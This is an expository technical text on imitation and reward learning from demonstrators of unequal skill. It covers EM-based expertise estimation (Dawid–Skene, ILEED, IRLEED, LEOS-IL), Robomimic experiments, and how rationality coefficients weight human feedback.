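Abreu and colleagues call this effect skill selection. For two demonstrators a and b, they proved that an average policy can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is the reward a person earns in a situation, g is that person's share of its recordings and E is the average over the situations in the test. In other words, whoever does better in a situation must also tend to record it more. This is necessary but not sufficient. If one cook is better at everything and also records more of everything, the condition holds, yet the average still can't beat that cook. Robot data may also show the reverse pattern, since clumsy operators spend longer in difficult situations.

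The same paper calls the voting effect skill denoising and adds skill generalisation, in which a model combines facts that no single person knew all of. To test all three effects, the team created a network of facts about fictional people and places and had simulated experts write short paragraphs about it. In each test, a language model had to complete facts from the network.

In the denoising experiment, each expert knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on 100 such experts completed more than 80% of the facts correctly when it always chose its most probable answer. At τ = 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. These conditions favour voting because the experts' errors were independent by design. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often share misconceptions.

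To test selection, the team divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert knowledge of only 1% or 10% of the network. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to the topics they knew, and it was nearly perfect with enough experts. Many narrow specialists can therefore be an excellent source together if they mostly stay silent about other topics.

Generalisation was harder. One expert might know which town a woman was born in while another knows which country the town is in, and the model must answer which country she was born in. A Llama model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly after training on 80,000 examples of combined facts, each combination falling within a single expert's area. A shortcut based on which names occur together scored 20%. More varied wording in the single-fact paragraphs raised the model's accuracy to 37%. Letting it write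 down the intermediate step, here the town, raised accuracy to over 60%. The model then only has to retrieve two facts, each known to some expert, so the task becomes one of selection.

### Adding weaker operators to robot data

A team with a few good recordings often has to decide whether to add worse ones. Mandlekar and colleagues tested this directly with the Robomimic data. They trained clones, with and without a memory of earlier steps, to do the nut task using recordings from different combinations of three pairs of operators (better, okay and worse), and averaged the results of three training runs.

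| Training data | Demonstrations | Success without memory | Success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better pair | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Better and okay pairs | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| Better and worse pairs | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| All three pairs | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

For networks with a memory, adding the worse pair raised success from 66.0% to 73.3%, and using all six people raised it to 78.0%. For networks without one, adding the worse pair lowered success from 58.7% to 46.7%. The salt example suggests that the drop may happen because a network that can't tell what it has just done switches between different people's methods halfway through.

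Adding the weaker operators' demonstrations doubled and then tripled the amount of data, so the gains don't show that those demonstrations were as good as more from the better pair would have been. In the last row, 200 demonstrations from a single experienced person did better than 300 from the mixed group. That person was also faster than the better pair, so the advantage may come from skill, from having only one style to copy, or both.

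To measure the effects of quality and quantity separately, Guo and colleagues trained 768 clones with a memory on 12 to 100 demonstrations of the nut task, varying the shares from the better and worse pairs of demonstrators. Under the usual limit of 25 seconds per attempt, clones needed 1.55 times as much data from the worse pair as from the better pair to reach the same success rate. Much of that gap came from slowness, because the factor fell to 1.11 when the robot had 100 seconds. On the easier task of moving a can, most of the gap remained even with more time.

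Mixing the two pairs' demonstrations reduced their value further. If each worse demonstration kept the value it had on its own, a half-and-half dataset would need to be 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1.55) = 1.22 times as large as one from the better pair to perform as well. It actually had to be 13% larger than that, and extra time did not reduce this penalty. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds per attempt, the mixture's success rate was 47%, compared with 57% for the better pair's data and 52% for the worse pair's.

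Mixing demonstrators can hurt even when all of them are skilled. With 40 demonstrations in total, clones of one operator from the better pair did better on average than clones of both together. Guo and colleagues consider their results consistent with the explanation that people work at different speeds, so the same situation appears in the data with different actions.

Worse demonstrations that have already been recorded can still be worth keeping. Adding an equal number of them to a set of better ones raised success at all four sizes the team compared. Under the 25-second limit, adding 40 worse demonstrations to 40 better ones helped about as much as adding 18 better ones would have. But worse demonstrations also take nearly twice as long to record, so building a whole dataset from them saves money only if the worse operators earn less than a third of the better operators' hourly pay.

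To stop slow operators from gaining extra weight, Guo and colleagues retrained their clones so that every demonstration had the same chance of selection, whatever its length. The penalty for mixing was 14%, compared with 15% under the usual method in the same experiment, a difference well within the noise. Equal weight per demonstration still treats good and bad operators alike. Other methods, such as the one in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022), are designed to estimate from the recordings which operators are skilled.

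## Estimating expertise from the demonstrations alone

Log-odds weights require each person's chance of being right. A company that buys recordings from strangers doesn't know those chances and has no list of right actions to check the recordings against. Medicine had a similar problem decades earlier, when clinicians recorded different answers from the same patient and nobody knew the true one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from the recorded answers alone.

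The task looks circular because we need the right answers to count each person's errors, and we need the error rates to work out which answers are probably right. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene describe the method as slow but sure.

### Expectation-maximisation on twenty pans

Suppose the expert and two average cooks look at 20 pans of onions and say whether to lower the heat. Nobody knows the right answers. For simplicity, assume that both answers are equally common and that each cook has a single accuracy. The last three columns give the probability that the majority is right.

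| Who disagrees with the other two | Pans | At the start | First round | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The expert | 2 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| First average cook | 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Second average cook | 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

- **Starting guess.** Treat the majority as right on every pan. The expert is then right on 18 pans out of 20, or 0.9, and each average cook on 16, or 0.8.
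- **Expectation step.** Use these accuracies and Bayes' rule to find how likely each answer is to be right. Where the expert stands alone, the odds in favour of the other two are (0.8/0.2) × (0.8/0.2) ÷ (0.9/0.1) = 16/9, a probability of 0.64.
- **Maximisation step.** Re-estimate each accuracy as the average probability that the cook was right. For the expert this is (10 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.36 + 8 × 0.90)/20 = 0.89. For each average cook it is (10 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.90)/20 = 0.76.

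The average cooks' estimates fall more than the expert's, so their joint opinion counts for less in the next round. By the fourth round, when the expert disagrees with the other two about a pan, the expert is more likely to be right. The estimates settle at 0.95 for the expert and 0.72 for each of the others.

All of this information comes from how often people agree. If two judges make independent mistakes and have accuracies p and q, then

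2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

The expert agrees with each average cook on 14 pans, and the average cooks agree with each other on 12. The left-hand side is therefore 0.4 for each pair that includes the expert and 0.2 for the other pair. Combining the three equations gives (2p − 1)² = 0.4 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.8 for the expert, so p = 0.95. Her estimate is high because the average cooks agree with her more than they agree with each other.

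This method fails if the average cooks share mistakes, perhaps because they had the same teacher. They would then agree more often, and the method would overestimate their skill. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls independence the model's key assumption. It describes the model as a simplification of reality that has still been widely used to combine many annotators' answers.

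Dawid and Skene's full model gives each person a separate set of error rates for each true answer. It can therefore describe a cook who says "lower it" every time, and so is always right when the heat should come down and always wrong when it shouldn't. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) notes that, with two possible answers, researchers call this the two-coin model, and call the version with one accuracy per person the one-coin model. The full model needs more data because it has more to estimate. With ten possible answers, it has 90 numbers for each person.

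### Why demonstrations are harder than labels

Annotators can all label the same photographs, but demonstrators may never face the same situation. If only the careless cook burns the onions, no other recording shows what to do with a burnt pan. Beliaev and colleagues point out that a demonstrator's actions also affect which situations come next, whereas labeling one photograph doesn't change the next one.

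A second difficulty is that several actions may be good. One cook stirs clockwise and another anticlockwise, and neither is wrong, so disagreement between demonstrators is weaker evidence of error than disagreement between labellers. When the actions are arm movements measured in centimetres, no two people do exactly the same thing. A learner then needs a model of skilled and unskilled behaviour before it can compare people.

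### ILEED: expertise that varies with the situation

Beliaev and colleagues supply such a model in their method, ILEED. It represents each situation s as a short list of numbers f(s), which describe how much the situation calls for each of several skills. Each person i has a list of the same length, ωᵢ, which describes how good they are at each skill. The expertise level multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

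ρ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−f(s)·ωᵢ))

Nobody tells the learner what the skills are. It finds whatever lists fit the recordings best.

The model then assumes that a person follows the best policy π* to the extent of their expertise and otherwise acts at random. With K possible actions,

P(action) = ρ × π*(action | situation) + (1 − ρ)/K

For continuous movements, ILEED uses a different formula, in which the person aims at the same movements as the best policy but with a spread that grows as expertise falls.

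Training adjusts the policy, the situation lists and the personal lists together, so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible. If every expertise level is 1, this is plain cloning. Otherwise, the effect on the policy is cloning with a weight on each recorded action, equal to the probability that the action came from the best policy and not from the random part:

weight = ρπ* ÷ (ρπ* + (1 − ρ)/K)

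Suppose there are three actions, and the learner currently estimates that the best policy lowers the heat with probability 0.8 and leaves it alone with probability 0.1. For a cook with an expertise level of 0.8, lowering the heat gets a weight of 0.91 and leaving it alone gets 0.55. For a cook with a level of 0.2, the weights are 0.38 and 0.07. The learner can therefore keep a weak cook's sensible actions while discounting most of the rest, an approach that Sojib and colleagues' results on faulty stretches would support.

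Beliaev and colleagues work through a small example with two people and two skills. Each person is expert at one skill and nearly random at the other, where their expertise level is about 0.14. In a situation that calls only for the first skill, the best policy and the first person both pick a certain action 80% of the time, while the second person picks it 40% of the time. Cloning learns the average, 60%. ILEED recovers 80% because the recordings fit two specialists better than two identical people.

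### When ILEED can recover the best policy

If people behave as the model assumes, the best policy is always among the answers that fit the data best, but other answers may fit equally well. Suppose the expert lowers the heat 80% of the time and does each of two other things 10% of the time. That mix could be the best policy, with her expertise level at 1, or the best policy could be to always lower the heat, with her level at 0.7, since 0.7 × 1 + 0.3/3 = 0.8 and 0.3/3 = 0.1. We can't tell which from recordings of this situation alone.

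Beliaev and colleagues proved that the answer is unique under four conditions:

- The learner's family of policies includes the best one.
- Every demonstrator sometimes visits every situation.
- The learner already knows the correct list f(s) for each situation.
- Situations overlap in the skills they need, in such a way that no rescaling of the expertise levels could fit the data equally well.

The overlap helps because a cook's ability to fry and season at once depends on the same numbers as the ability to do either alone. To mistake the best frying policy for a different one, the learner would have to change everyone's frying expertise by the same factor. That would change their expertise at the combined job by a different amount for each person, and its estimates would no longer fit the recordings. With more people, an accidental fit becomes less likely.

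The third condition is the hardest to meet because in practice the learner has to estimate the lists from the same recordings, a case the proof doesn't cover.

### How well ILEED works

ILEED's main test on human demonstrations used the Robomimic nut task. The table compares its success rates with those of a behavioral cloning policy with memory.

| Operators in the data | Cloning | ILEED | Gain in points |
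|---|---|---|---|
| Worse pair | 39.3% | 46.7% | 7.4 |
| Okay pair | 45.3% | 53.3% | 8.0 |
| Better pair | 66.0% | 72.7% | 6.7 |
| Worse and okay | 55.3% | 59.3% | 4.0 |
| Worse and better | 73.3% | 77.3% | 4.0 |
| Okay and better | 74.0% | 77.3% | 3.3 |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0 |
| Average | 61.6% | 66.4% | 4.8 |

The largest gains are on data from a single pair of similar operators, and there is no gain on data from all six. If the improvement came from discounting weak operators, we would expect it to be largest where skill varies most. Part of the benefit may therefore come from something else, such as the wider spread of movements that the model allows. The evidence is also noisy because each figure averages only three training runs. Beliaev and colleagues also copied the cloning results from the Robomimic paper instead of running both methods side by side.

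Tests in simulated grid worlds raise the same doubt. In one, the learner had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. When only one of the ten simulated demonstrators was competent, ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91 and cloning earned 0.18. But when all ten were almost perfect, ILEED still led by 0.94 to 0.63, although there were hardly any poor demonstrators to discount. The demonstrators' mistakes in these tests were uniformly random, as ILEED assumes.

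Training can also settle on a poor answer. In a separate test with the same obstacles, a single training run beat the average demonstrator only 37% of the time. Training 20 times and keeping the run that made the recordings most probable raised this to 84%.

Chess gives better evidence that ILEED can measure skill. Beliaev and colleagues took endgames with only kings and pawns from about 10 million Lichess games, sorted the players into five groups by rating and hid the ratings from the learner. From the weakest group to the strongest, ILEED estimated expertise levels of 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329, which is the correct order. A random ordering would be correct once in 120 attempts. But the top two groups are practically tied, and each group pools a fifth of the players, so the test doesn't show that ILEED can rank individuals.

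ILEED's distinguishing feature is that it lets a demonstrator's expertise vary with the situation. None of these results used that feature, because adding it didn't help. To test it, the team joined three grid-world tasks in a row and simulated three specialists, each perfect at one task and acting well only part of the time at the other two.

| How often specialists act well outside their speciality | Best demonstrator | ILEED |
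|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.89 |

When the specialists were nearly useless outside their own task, plain cloning scored only 0.10 and ILEED scored 0.70. ILEED scored 0.19 when it used a single expertise level per person, so most of its score depended on estimating which tasks each person was good at. When everybody was good at everything, ILEED and plain cloning (0.88) both scored below the best demonstrator, so the shortfall probably reflects the ordinary losses of imitation rather than bad weighting.

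### IRLEED: a personal bias in each reward

ILEED treats every departure from the best policy as noise, which is the wrong description of a cook who always adds the cream too early. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, extend the idea to reward functions with a method called IRLEED. Person i acts on the reward r + εᵢ, where r is the shared reward that the robot should learn and εᵢ is a personal bias. Each person also has their own rationality coefficient βᵢ, so the model separates aiming at the wrong thing from aiming badly:

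P(action) ∝ exp(βᵢ × long-run value of the action under r + εᵢ)

Training compares what each person did with what the model predicts for them, then makes three adjustments:

- The shared reward r moves to close everybody's gap at once, with each person's gap multiplied by their βᵢ.
- Each bias εᵢ moves to close that person's gap alone.
- Each βᵢ rises if the person earns more, by their own estimated reward, than the model predicts, and falls if they earn less.

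The solution isn't unique, because adding any amount to the shared reward and subtracting it from everyone's bias leaves every prediction unchanged. The learner could even set the shared reward to zero and give each person a separate one, which would explain the recordings but leave the robot without a goal. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalise large biases. This pulls the shared reward towards the average of the personal ones, so biases in different directions tend to cancel. But if most cooks overvalue early cream, the shared reward will overvalue it too.

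Four experiments compared IRLEED with standard methods:

- **Grid world.** Five simulated demonstrators had varying amounts of bias and noise, in 121 combinations. IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those of standard inverse reinforcement learning. The advantage was greatest for people who reliably pursued a slightly wrong goal. Only here did the paper examine the learned reward itself.
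- **Simple control tasks.** With three noisy and biased demonstrators and no practice, IRLEED landed a simulated spacecraft with 1.34 times the best demonstrator's return. ILEED reached 0.84 times that return, and IQ, the inverse method that IRLEED builds on, reached 0.81. When all the demonstrators were good, the three methods were nearly equal.
- **Atari games.** The team combined recordings of a trained program with recordings of skilled people. In the game Qbert, adding the human recordings raised IRLEED's score from 8,049 to 9,336, but raised IQ's only from 8,092 to 8,182.
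- **A hopping robot.** IRLEED did better than IQ on a mixture of recordings from a good, a middling and a nearly untrained policy. It still did worse than training on the good recordings alone.

The Atari result is uncertain evidence that IRLEED can estimate expertise, because it may have learned how useful each source was for training rather than how well the person played. The human players averaged 17,340 points at Qbert against the program's 14,760, yet policies trained only on the human recordings scored about 1,000. Those recordings came from screenshots of web browsers, with different colours and timing from the simulated game.

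Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that they can't guarantee a better estimate of the reward than standard methods give. Their evidence is mostly about how well the resulting policies perform.

### LEOS-IL: guessing who produced each action

Pan and colleagues' method, LEOS-IL, assumes that every recorded step comes either from the best policy or from one unknown worse policy, and that people differ only in the proportion of steps from each. Unlike ILEED's random actions, the worse policy can have a pattern. Nobody has marked the steps as good or bad, so the learner trains on who produced each step, which is known.

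Suppose two cooks record the same number of steps, and the best policy produces 90% of the first cook's steps and 10% of the second's. The first cook then took 90% of the good steps and 10% of the bad ones. A network that learns to predict which cook took a step therefore also learns to distinguish good steps from bad ones. If it gives a probability of 0.9 that the first cook took a step, the step is certainly good, and if it gives 0.1, the step is certainly bad.

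This works only if the cooks differ in skill. If their skill levels are 15% and 5%, the first cook takes 75% of the good steps and 47% of the bad ones, which is a much weaker signal. If their levels are equal, knowing which cook took a step doesn't help determine whether it was good.

LEOS-IL doesn't know the levels in advance, so it alternates in the style of EM:

1. Give each person a random expertise level between 0.1 and 0.9.
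2. Train the network to predict who produced each step, and use the current levels to convert its predictions into quality scores.
3. Set each person's level to the share of their steps that score above 0.5, then return to step 2.

If the levels become nearly equal, the method restarts with new random levels. It then uses the scores as a reward while the robot practises in simulation, and keeps revising them during practice.

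Pan and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots that run, walk or swim. Six simulated demonstrators supplied 5,000 steps each, taken from a fully trained policy and an early, half-trained one. Their expertise levels ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the other. The last column gives results for GAIL, an established imitation method, trained only on the steps known to be good.

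| Range | Robot | Cloning | ILEED | LEOS-IL | Good steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.9 | Ant | 1,342 | 1,428 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| 0.1–0.9 | HalfCheetah | 2,318 | 1,526 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| 0.1–0.9 | Swimmer | 21 | 17 | 305 | 294 |
| 0.1–0.9 | Walker2d | 308 | 440 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| 0.05–0.15 | Ant | 1,473 | 1,377 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| 0.05–0.15 | HalfCheetah | 3,754 | 3,768 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
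| 0.05–0.15 | Swimmer | 28 | 34 | 195 | 244 |
| 0.05–0.15 | Walker2d | 437 | 605 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

In the wide range, LEOS-IL earned at least twice as much as any rival that had to learn from the mixed data, and its estimates of expertise were almost exact. In the narrow range, it overestimated every demonstrator. For the Ant robot, it ranked the demonstrators correctly but estimated their expertise at 0.15 to 0.25, when the true levels were 0.05 to 0.15. Depending on the robot, only 43% to 79% of the steps it first labelled good were actually good. Revising the scores during practice raised this share to between 88% and 99.9%.

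The comparison with ILEED doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because LEOS-IL had about three million steps of practice in simulation, whereas ILEED and cloning learned only from the 30,000 recorded steps. ILEED beat cloning in five of the eight rows and lost in three. Its advantage over cloning seems to shrink when mistakes have a pattern, as they did here.

Pan and colleagues also gave LEOS-IL the true fraction of good steps, which a real user might not know. The method holds this fraction fixed while it revises its scores. In the narrow range, where the true fraction was 0.1, setting it to 0.2 cut the Ant robot's reward from 5,932 to 1,757. Setting it to 0.05 did almost no harm, so a user who doesn't know the fraction should guess low.

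A more basic worry is that real people are recognisable for reasons unrelated to skill. A left-handed cook is easy to identify from every step, good or bad, and the fifth cook can be identified by his use of chilli. A network that predicts who produced a step will pick up such traits, and LEOS-IL may then treat them as differences in quality. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem, because all the simulated demonstrators drew on the same two policies.

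### The label-swap problem

The calculation for the twenty pans gave (2p − 1)² = 0.8 for the expert, which has two solutions. The expert could be right 95% of the time or 5% of the time. In the second case, each average cook is right 28% of the time, and every answer that looked right is wrong. Both solutions predict exactly the same pattern of agreement, so data from more pans could not show which is correct, however many were added.

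*Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues, 2004) calls this a permutation-type nonidentifiability, because exchanging the categories leaves the fit unchanged. The paper removes it with a constraint, for example that people are more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a page in the manual for the statistics program Stan, suggests a softer remedy, a prior that favours annotators who do better than chance. An error bound in *Snorkel* (2017), a paper on producing training labels from unreliable sources, requires only that the average accuracy be above one half. Starting EM from the majority's answers usually has the same effect as these assumptions.

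Each method therefore needs some assumption from outside the recordings to fix which behaviour is good.

| Method | What fixes which behaviour is good | When this misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | People are right more often than wrong | Most people share a misconception |
| ILEED | Bad actions are spread evenly over all the options | People repeat the same mistake |
| IRLEED | Personal rewards differ only slightly from a shared one | Most people are biased in the same direction |
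| LEOS-IL | An expert checks at least one step | The expert is wrong, or the step is untypical |

LEOS-IL needs the expert because its two policies have no built-in difference. Swapping them and replacing every expertise level α with 1 − α fits the recordings equally well. In their main tests, Pan and colleagues asked the expert about five steps and reversed all the labels if most answers contradicted them. A single question worked about as well, because the learner had already sorted the steps into two groups and needed only to know which was which. Pan and colleagues also assume that some steps certainly come from the best policy and others certainly don't, since otherwise the expertise levels would not be determined.

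ILEED doesn't need an extra question to tell good behaviour from bad, because it defines bad behaviour as random, which can't be swapped with the best policy. But a consistent mistake doesn't look random. In the example from the discussion of low-temperature sampling, one person is right 60% of the time and the other two wrongly switch the heat off 70% of the time. With equal amounts of data from each, ILEED's model fits best when it treats the two weaker people as perfect experts and the stronger one as acting at random. The average log-likelihood per action is then −0.77, compared with −0.96 if the stronger person is the expert and the other two are random. The estimated best policy switches the heat off 70% of the time, whereas plain cloning would do so 47% of the time.

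## Weighting people when inferring a reward function

A learner that infers a reward function can discount unreliable people by giving each person a separate rationality coefficient β, which weights that person's choices.

Suppose option A is either 1 unit better or 1 unit worse than option B. A person's choice of A multiplies the odds that A is better by e^β, which is about 7.4 for somebody with β = 2 and 1.65 for somebody with β = 0.5. Each choice of A therefore adds β to the log odds that A is better, so four independent choices by people with β = 0.5 provide as much evidence as one choice by somebody with β = 2. This weight is also the log odds that the person chooses the better option. For example, somebody with β = 2 is right 88% of the time, and log(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2.

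Usually the learner doesn't know the size of the difference either, and looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Each choice then pushes the estimated difference towards the chosen option with a force of

β × (1 − the probability that the current estimate gave to that choice)

Suppose the current estimate is that A is better by 1. If the person with β = 2 picks B, the push is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, compared with 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31 for the person with β = 0.5. If both people pick A, the pushes are 0.24 and 0.19. The more reliable person counts for nearly six times as much as the other when contradicting the current estimate, but only slightly more when confirming it.

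Choices alone can't determine the scale of β, so the ratios between people's coefficients usually matter more than their absolute size. The absolute size matters when something else determines the scale of the rewards, or when the learner must set its confidence from only a few choices.

### Overestimating and underestimating β

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tested wrong values of β on simulated people in a 10-by-10 grid of tiles, where each colour earned a different reward. They could demonstrate a route, compare two routes or stop a moving robot. After five responses, the learner weighed 1,000 candidate reward functions, and its score depended on how much reward a robot would lose by acting on the learner's average belief.

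A learner that assumed β = 1 lost far more reward than one given the true β when people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, but only a little more when they were more reliable. In the second case, its reward estimates were less accurate but still led to good routes.

The paper gives three propositions to explain this asymmetry:

- **A mistake counts heavily against the true reward.** If a choice loses some reward, its probability under the true reward function is at most exp(−β × reward lost). For a loss of 1, that is 0.37 if the learner assumes β = 1 and 0.007 if it assumes β = 5.
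- **A high β makes the learner confident.** At β = 0 it regards every candidate as equally plausible after a choice. As β grows without limit, it rules out every candidate under which the choice was not the best.
- **A low β does no harm if the person is perfect.** The true reward function then fits the choices best, whatever value the learner assumes.

The proof of the third proposition leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. With any finite β above 0, a reward function that rates the chosen option far above the alternatives fits the choice better than one that rates it slightly above them. So if the chosen option is in fact only slightly better, the true reward function is not the best fit. The evidence that underestimating β does little harm therefore comes mainly from the simulations.

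Those simulations also included only one person at a time. In a group, the loss of accuracy depends on who is misjudged. Suppose two average cooks with β = 1 and the careless cook, with β = 0.5, choose between two options that differ by one unit. With the correct weights, the learner follows the majority, which is right 78% of the time. If the learner assumes β = 3 for the careless cook, she outvotes the other two and accuracy falls to 62%. If it ignores her, accuracy is 73%, so overrating her does more harm than ignoring her.

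If the expert, whose β really is 3, takes her place, following the expert alone is right 95% of the time. Treating the expert as average reduces this to 91%, and ignoring the expert reduces it to 73%. The paper recommends using a low estimate when β is uncertain. This is sensible for someone who may be careless, but it can waste the contribution of a very good demonstrator.

### Fitting β on tasks with a known reward

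The same paper estimates β by telling people which reward to pursue and then finding the β that makes their responses most probable. For choices between two options whose rewards differ by one unit, this estimate is the log-odds of picking the better option. A cook who picks the better option 16 times out of 20 has an estimated β of log(16/4) = 1.39.

The experiments used four known rewards with five responses each. If each response were a choice between two options, those 20 choices would leave considerable doubt about β. For the cook who got 16 right, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 58% to 92%, which corresponds to a β between 0.3 and 2.4. For a cook who got all 20 right, the estimate of β would be infinite. A demonstrated route provides more information than a single choice because every step is a choice. In the simulations, the average error in β was about 0.05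 for each of the three kinds of feedback.

Fitting β also helped with some people who didn't follow the Boltzmann model. The team simulated people who were short-sighted, people who gave too much weight to the most intense moment of a route, and people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β reduced the loss for the first two biases. For people with both, the share of achievable reward lost fell from 0.37 with β = 1 to 0.11 with a fitted β, which is close to the 0.05 lost by a learner with an exact model of the biases.

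Fitting β on known rewards didn't help with the optimists, because their best-fitting β changed from one reward to another. When the optimism was strong, every candidate reward also explained their behaviour about equally badly. A low β reduces how much the learner trusts a person, but it doesn't indicate in which direction the person errs.

The team then ran a user study with seven people, who steered a dot across the grid with the arrow keys at six steps per second. The dot kept sliding if they didn't press a key in time. They also compared pairs of routes, with no time limit. For each of five rewards, the team fitted β on the other four and tested how well the learner recovered the fifth. Fitting β improved on β = 1 for the demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for the comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The clearest gain came when the learner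 could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001).

The study shows that one person can need two coefficients, one for demonstrations and one for comparisons. In the simulations, the learner gained more information from comparisons than from demonstrations when β was low, and less when β was high, even if the person was equally reliable at both. A noisy demonstrator can take many routes that reveal little, whereas the learner can ask for a comparison between two routes that differ in something important.

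The participants saw the points for each colour on the screen. It is uncertain whether a β fitted on such a game would hold when people pursue their own goals, and the paper acknowledges that it may be hard to get someone to adopt a known reward.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to compare people's β without knowing how much better one option is than the other. Everybody compares the same two items repeatedly, and the analyst knows only which is better. The log-odds that a person chooses correctly equal β times the gap in reward between the items. Because the gap is the same for everybody, the ratio of two people's log-odds equals the ratio of their βs. If an expert cook is right 95% of the time and an average cook 73%, their log-odds are 2.94 and 0.99, so the expert's β is about three times as large.

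In 100 simulations with two people whose coefficients were 0.01 and 1, this procedure had a mean squared error of 0.061. Freedman and colleagues call it accurate, but they rescaled the larger estimate to exactly 1, so most of the error must be in the smaller one. A typical error of about 0.25 is large for a true value of 0.01. The procedure can tell a good judge from a nearly random one, but this test doesn't show that it can make finer distinctions.

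### Using a limit on each person's shortfall

A learner can also allow for differences in skill without modelling how people make mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes that one demonstrator is optimal and that the learner knows an upper limit on how much reward each of the others loses. The learner keeps every reward function consistent with both assumptions.

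Suppose the expert is optimal and always lowers the heat, while another cook always leaves it. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. From the expert alone, the learner knows that

reward of lowering − reward of leaving ≥ 0

If the other cook loses at most 0.2, it also knows that

reward of lowering − reward of leaving ≤ 0.2

On a square with one reward along each axis, the expert's behaviour rules out half of the area. The other cook, though a worse demonstrator, reduces the remaining area from 0.50 to 0.18, ruling out almost two-thirds of the reward functions that the expert's behaviour left open.

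This works only if the second cook acts differently from the expert and still does nearly as well. The learner gains nothing from her if she copies the expert, or if she might lose as much as 1. How often she acts differently also matters, because the limit applies to her average loss across all pots. If she leaves the heat up in only one pot out of ten, a limit of 0.2 per pot allows the gap to be as large as 0.2/0.1 = 2, which rules nothing out because rewards can't differ by more than 1. Over longer tasks, the learner must also account for how often she gets into the situation.

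Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller set of rewards from all the demonstrators is at least as hard as estimating the larger set from the expert alone. It can take many more demonstrations when the extra demonstrators act partly at random, because the learner must first estimate how often they take each action.

Few learners will have access to a perfect expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does not require one. It keeps every reward function under which each demonstrator's loss stays within a declared limit. If the expert may lose up to 0.1 and the other cook up to 0.3, lowering the heat could be anywhere from 0.1 worse to 0.3 better. The learner can no longer identify the best action, but it can rule out either action being much worse than the other.

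These limits have the same asymmetry as β had in the simulations. A limit that is too loose leaves unnecessary candidates in the set, but one that is too tight overrates the person and can exclude the true reward function, which further data cannot restore. The limit is also hard to set, because doing so means judging how much reward a cook loses before knowing what the rewards are.

### Why a less reliable person can tell the learner more

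A learner may be able to choose whom to ask for feedback, which matters when feedback is expensive. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found that a less reliable person is often more informative than the most reliable one. Under the Boltzmann model, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so their mistakes reveal how close the options are.

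Suppose A is better than B, and the learner has to infer whether the gap is 0.1 or 2. Somebody with β = 1 picks B 47.5% of the time if the gap is 0.1 and 12% of the time if it is 2, so 100 independent choices make the two easy to tell apart. Somebody with β = 50 picks B less than 1% of the time if the gap is 0.1 and almost never if it is 2. That person's choices show the learner which option is better, but almost nothing about the size of the gap.

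The size of the gap between two rewards matters whenever a decision involves a trade-off. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends conferences to a student, who finds applied papers most relevant, benchmark papers next and theory papers least. One conference has 80% applied papers and 20% theory, and another has 20% applied and 80% benchmarks. If the relevance scores are 8, 5 and 1, the first conference is better, averaging 6.6 against 5.6. If applied papers score only 6, the second is better, averaging 5.2 against 5.0. The three kinds of paper rank in the same order in both cases, so a professor who never makes a mistake would give the same answers when asked which of two kinds is more relevant.

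Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a standard measure of how much one answer tells the learner about the size of a gap. When the learner has one unknown gap to estimate, it is

information = β² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the person's chance of picking the better option. The first factor rises with β, but p × (1 − p) falls towards zero as mistakes disappear. For a gap of 1:

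| β | Chance of being right | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

The maximum comes where β times the gap is about 2.4. To measure a gap, the learner should therefore ask someone who gets that question right about 92% of the time; asking someone who answers at random is still useless.

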